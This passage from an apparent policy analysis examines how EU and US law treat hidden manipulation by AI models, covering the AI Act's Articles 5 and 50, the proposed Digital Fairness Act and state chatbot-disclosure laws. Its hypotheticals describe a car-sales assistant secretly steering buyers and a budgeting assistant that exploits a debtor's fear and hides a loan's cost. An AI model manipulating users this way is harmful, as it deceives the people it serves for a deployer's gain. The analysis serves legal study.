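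| System prompts | The text already exists, so companies needn't write anything new or take sides | The prompt itself may be protected speech |
| Test results | Scores on accepted tests could be factual | Many tests don't reliably measure what they are supposed to |

The groups don't think current tests are good enough to be compulsory. For now, they would use test results to check what companies already claim in their advertising. If a company says its assistant is impartial, the FTC could ask what evidence it has. The company wouldn't have to say anything new to the public.

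The America First Policy Institute's *AI Transparency* also calls for mandatory disclosure, including of training data sources and evaluation methods, so disclosure has some support on both sides of the dispute over "woke" AI. But the institute wants companies to disclose the values built into their systems too. That requirement would be harder to defend in court than one covering facts such as data sources, because it may force a company to describe itself in politically contested terms.

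Courts might strike down any of these duties, since some seem to be reconsidering how broadly *Zauderer* applies. A rule on system prompts would help the family most, if it covered deployers such as the car site.

Lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the prompt companies must publish. If companies had to publish all of it, they wouldn't need to describe their own motives, but they could argue that the burden is too great. A rule covering only instructions that favour a product would be less burdensome and fairly easy to follow, since the car site knows which line promotes the Birch. A similar rule for instructions that favour a political view would be much riskier, because companies would have to decide which of their instructions were political.

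## Europe's ban on hidden manipulation, and laws on saying that an AI is speaking

Under the FTC's draft, the car site could keep promoting the Birch as long as it told customers clearly enough. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulation by AI outright, and a notice doesn't automatically make it legal. The ban covers only manipulation that is likely to do serious harm, so it probably doesn't cover the Birch instruction. Article 50 of the same Act, like several US state laws, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, but these laws seldom require companies to disclose what the AI is trying to get people to do.

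### What counts as banned manipulation

The ban applies to companies that put an AI system on the market and to companies that use one. To show that a company broke it, a regulator needs all of the following:

1. **A technique.** The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. **Distorted behaviour.** The techniques are meant to change people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect.
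3. **An impaired decision.** They do so by appreciably reducing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. **Significant harm.** The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain each element with examples. Subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice, and misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people miss another. Manipulative techniques exploit biases or weaknesses, for instance by tailoring a message to someone's personal data. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

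The first draft of the ban covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later changes added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it. The final version can therefore cover a model that learns to manipulate people because its training rewarded it. The Commission would excuse a provider if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken proper precautions.

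The ban can also cover influence that people notice but can't resist. This is closer to Klenk's view of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues, who think manipulation has to be hidden.

The Commission borrows EU consumer law's test of whether a practice is likely to affect an average person's decision, so regulators don't have to prove that a particular person chose differently. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead people if a company presents it in a distorting way, so the eight correct figures in the Birch answer would be no defence.

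The Commission says an informed decision requires some knowledge of the options, their risks and how the AI system might affect the person's own behaviour. The ban requires an appreciable impairment of the ability to make such a decision, which rules out minor influences. This limit matters because few chatbot users know much about how the system might affect their behaviour, so a regulator who took the definition literally could call almost any decision made with a chatbot uninformed.

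Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether it is reversible. The guidelines don't set a threshold in euros, and *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) calls the idea of significant harm ambiguous.

### A car and a loan

Suppose the family lives in Ireland, where the site sells the same two cars at the same figures, but in euros. The site's assistant has the same hidden instruction to encourage interest in the Birch.

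Suppose a woman in Europe owes €9,000 on her credit cards and is two months behind on her rent. She asks a budgeting app what to do. The company behind the app earns a commission from a lender and has instructed the app's AI assistant to steer people in debt towards that lender's loan. The assistant warns her that she could lose her flat if she waits. It mentions the low first payment, but not that she would repay more than twice what she borrowed. She takes the loan, can't keep up the payments and loses her flat.

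| What a regulator must show | The car assistant | The loan adviser |
|---|---|---|
| A banned technique | Arguable: the facts are right, but the site hid its aim and slanted the wording | Yes: it exploits her fear and hides the cost |
| Distorted behaviour | Plausible | Very likely |
| An impaired decision | Arguable | Yes |
| Significant harm | Almost certainly not | Yes |

The car assistant comes surprisingly close to breaking the ban. The Commission distinguishes manipulation, which is usually covert, from persuasion, which is open about the system's objectives. By that standard the Birch answer looks more like manipulation, although the Commission also says that ordinary advertising isn't manipulative in itself. The ebook experiment showed that hidden promotion can change many decisions.

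But the family got a bigger boot and a longer warranty for the extra €3,000. The guidelines count the number of people affected, but they also require the effect on each individual to be material and significant, so a total cost of €30 million across 10,000 families would not be enough on its own. The effect could meet that requirement if the extra €3,000 left the family unable to pay their rent.

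The philosophical arguments against hidden influence don't depend on harm, so they can support the contented family's complaint even though Article 5 can't. EU consumer law is more useful to the family because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading sales practices and, as the European Commission points out, doesn't require significant harm. The site may have broken that directive if hiding the instruction was likely to affect which car an average customer bought.

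The loan adviser resembles several of the Commission's examples of banned systems, including a chatbot that sells fraudulent financial products. It may also break Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation and is likely to cause them significant harm. Serious debt can count as such a situation. This second ban would be easier to apply because it doesn't require a hidden technique or an impaired ability to decide. The Commission would use the second ban if the app singled out people in debt, and the first if it gave everyone the same pitch.

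The app could have promoted the loan legally. If the assistant had stated the full cost, disclosed the commission and mentioned free debt advice, its answer would be hard to call manipulative, even if she had taken the loan and regretted it.

So an instruction to "encourage interest" in a product might be legal for a car but illegal for a loan. That seems reasonable given the penalties. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says regulators should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so heavy.

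The harm requirement can also permit well-meant influence. The Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit lasts. It would also allow subliminal language lessons if the learners know about the technique and agree to it. This resembles the case of the woman who asked an assistant to discourage her drinking. The smoking example is more troubling because the Commission doesn't say that the smokers agreed to the technique.

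### When a company has to say that it is using AI

Article 50 contains four duties:

1. Providers must design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
2. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect.
3. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them into categories by their physical characteristics.
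4. Deployers must label deepfakes, and also AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Act's definition of a provider includes companies that have an AI system developed and offer it under their own name. The car site would therefore probably be the provider of its assistant, even though another company trained the model.

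All four duties took effect on 2 August 2026, except that the second was delayed for systems already on the market. According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus gave those systems until 2 December, so the delay is now over.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how to carry out the second and fourth duties. Providers who follow it generally mark their output in several layers, so that detection doesn't depend on a single mark (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. Others must justify their own methods and can expect more questions from regulators. The code doesn't cover the first duty, so it doesn't change what a chatbot must tell the person using it.

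The European Commission explains how companies can tell people that they are talking to an AI in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). One prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people are more easily misled or more likely to become attached, such as in financial advice, health advice and AI companions. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. A notice buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the chatbot an "assistant" or stating that "services on this website use AI".

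Several systems in the earlier experiments fall outside these duties. The Commission says autocomplete doesn't interact directly with people, so the first duty wouldn't apply to the slanted writing assistants that changed people's opinions. A chatbot's summary of the news needs no public-interest label if only the person who asked for it can see it.

AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research are also exempt. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell that they are speaking to an AI. A team that repeated the Reddit experiment in the EU might therefore not have to identify its accounts as AI under Article 50, although research ethics and data protection law would still apply.

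A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Anyone can complain to the national authority under either article, a formal route that people who objected to Grok's instructions lacked. But someone who doesn't know about a hidden instruction has no reason to complain, and regulators also have difficulty detecting hidden aims.

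Formal enforcement of both articles began only on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. It is unclear whether any authority has since opened an investigation, and a fine within four months would be surprisingly quick. The Commission's examples aren't binding, but they are the best guide to what the ban covers until regulators or courts decide some cases.

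### Small shifts in opinion

The University of Oxford argues that neither the AI Act nor the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, directly addresses the small political shifts that AI editing tools introduce into people's posts, even if those shifts add up.

That is largely right about the AI Act's ban. Each edit is too small to appreciably impair anyone's decision, and a slight rise in support for gun control isn't obviously a harm. A regulator could point out that the ban covers effects on groups, and that the Commission's guidelines mention the formation of opinions and cumulative harm. But the regulator would still have to show that people made decisions they otherwise wouldn't have made, and that significant harm was likely to follow.

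Article 50 might cover some of these tools. Its marking duty exempts software that does standard editing or doesn't substantially change a text's meaning. If a tool turns a lukewarm post about abortion into a firm one, its provider may not qualify for the exemption. But the provider would only have to mark the post as AI-generated, not disclose which way the tool had shifted its stance.

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to public debate and elections. The assessment has to cover recommendation systems, advertising, moderation and any other relevant algorithms. X's "Explain this post" button seems to count as one, so X arguably has to consider whether the button's instructions favour one side of the abortion debate. But the Act doesn't clearly require X to remove a slant or tell users about it. The duty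 to assess and reduce risks also doesn't cover an editing tool in an ordinary word processor.

The headline of Oxford's announcement, that these tools "fall outside current regulation", is therefore an overstatement, though the claim that current laws don't *directly* address them is fair.

A law that did address editing tools could avoid part of the argument about neutral baselines, because the user's own draft can serve as the baseline. Regulators could require providers to test whether their tools preserve the writer's position, and to publish the results. Regulators wouldn't have to decide which position was correct.

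### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 to protect consumers as well online as offline. The European Parliament and the EU's national governments still have to agree on it. The rules would apply a year after the law came into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. Its Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. Nobody would have to show significant harm, which makes the ban much more promising than the AI Act for a case like the Birch. The Commission could investigate some infringements that affect much of the EU and fine companies up to 6% of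 their worldwide turnover.

It is less clear whether Article 10 would cover what a chatbot writes. Rules on deceptive interfaces usually deal with things like misleading buttons and hard-to-cancel subscriptions. The car assistant's window is an interface, but a court might not treat the assistant's choice of words as part of the interface's design. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say that people still need to consider whether the proposal would protect consumers well from problems with AI agents.

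The proposal is stricter about influencers, who would have to label every paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". An assistant's paid praise for a car is much like such a post. But the rule probably wouldn't apply to the car site, because it covers traders who exploit their popularity with an audience. Lawmakers could cover such cases by requiring the same label when a company pays for an AI's recommendation.

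Article 10 would protect people as consumers, so it would do little about political slants such as Grok's.

### American laws on chatbots

Several US states require companies to tell people that a chatbot isn't human. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes the laws in force or on the books in January 2026, which include these:

| State | What triggers the duty | When the notice must appear |
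|---|---|---|
| Maine | A business uses a bot with a consumer who might mistake it for a person | No set time, but it must be clear and conspicuous |
| New Jersey | A bot helps to sell or advertise goods or property | At the start |
| California | A business uses a bot to mislead someone about its identity, in order to deceive them about the content and encourage a sale | No set time, but it must be clear and conspicuous |
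| Utah | A consumer asks a seller whether it is using AI | When they ask, unless the seller has already disclosed it |

Utah also requires members of regulated professions to disclose AI at the start of high-risk conversations with clients.

Maine's law is the easiest of these to enforce, because nobody has to prove that the bot misled or injured anyone. California's is much harder to enforce, because it requires proof of what the business intended. It is also the only one of the four under which it matters whether the business is trying to deceive people about anything besides the bot's identity, although the notice only has to disclose that they are dealing with a bot.

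Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, require more frequent notices. New York's law requires one at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California's requires a reminder every three hours for users the company knows are children. Repeated notices may help someone who has grown attached to a chatbot, but most people using one to choose a car will finish long before the second notice is due.

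If the car site called its assistant "Sam" and gave it a photograph of a salesman, Maine and New Jersey would require a notice. The site could add "Sam is an AI" without changing the line about the Birch. The Reddit accounts weren't selling anything, so none of the four laws in the table would have required them to disclose that they were AI.

### What people learn from the notices

The table compares these duties by the four things that can be hidden from a user. It also includes the Digital Services Act's rule on advertising, which requires online platforms to show that something is an ad, who paid for it and the main reasons a user is seeing it.

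| Duty | That an AI is involved | That influence is present | Whose aim it serves | The technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice for chatbots | Yes | No | Only for AI agents | No |
| EU marks and labels on content | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU notice about emotion reading | Usually | No | No | Partly |
| EU rule on platform ads | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Proposed EU rule for influencers | No | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
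| US state chatbot laws | Yes | No | No | No |

The AI laws mostly require people to be told that an AI is involved, while the advertising rules require more disclosure about who wants to influence them and why. This is partly because lawmakers were worried about impersonation, for which a simple notice makes sense. Such a notice would have mattered a great deal to the members of r/changemyview, and it would matter to someone phoned by a cloned voice that imitates a relative and asks for money.

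A label does much less for people who open ChatGPT or a car site's AI assistant and already know it is an AI, as the earlier experiments on labels suggested. The Commission accepts that a labelled chatbot can still manipulate people badly enough to break Article 5.

The European Commission says that AI agents, which do things such as make bookings and negotiate contracts, must disclose on whose behalf they are acting as well as that they are AI. Article 50 explicitly requires only the disclosure that they are AI, so a court might not enforce the rest. If courts do enforce it, an agent negotiating for the Birch's maker would have to tell the family whom it was working for. The car site's own assistant would have to say that it was an AI working for the site, but not why the site wanted to sell the Birch.
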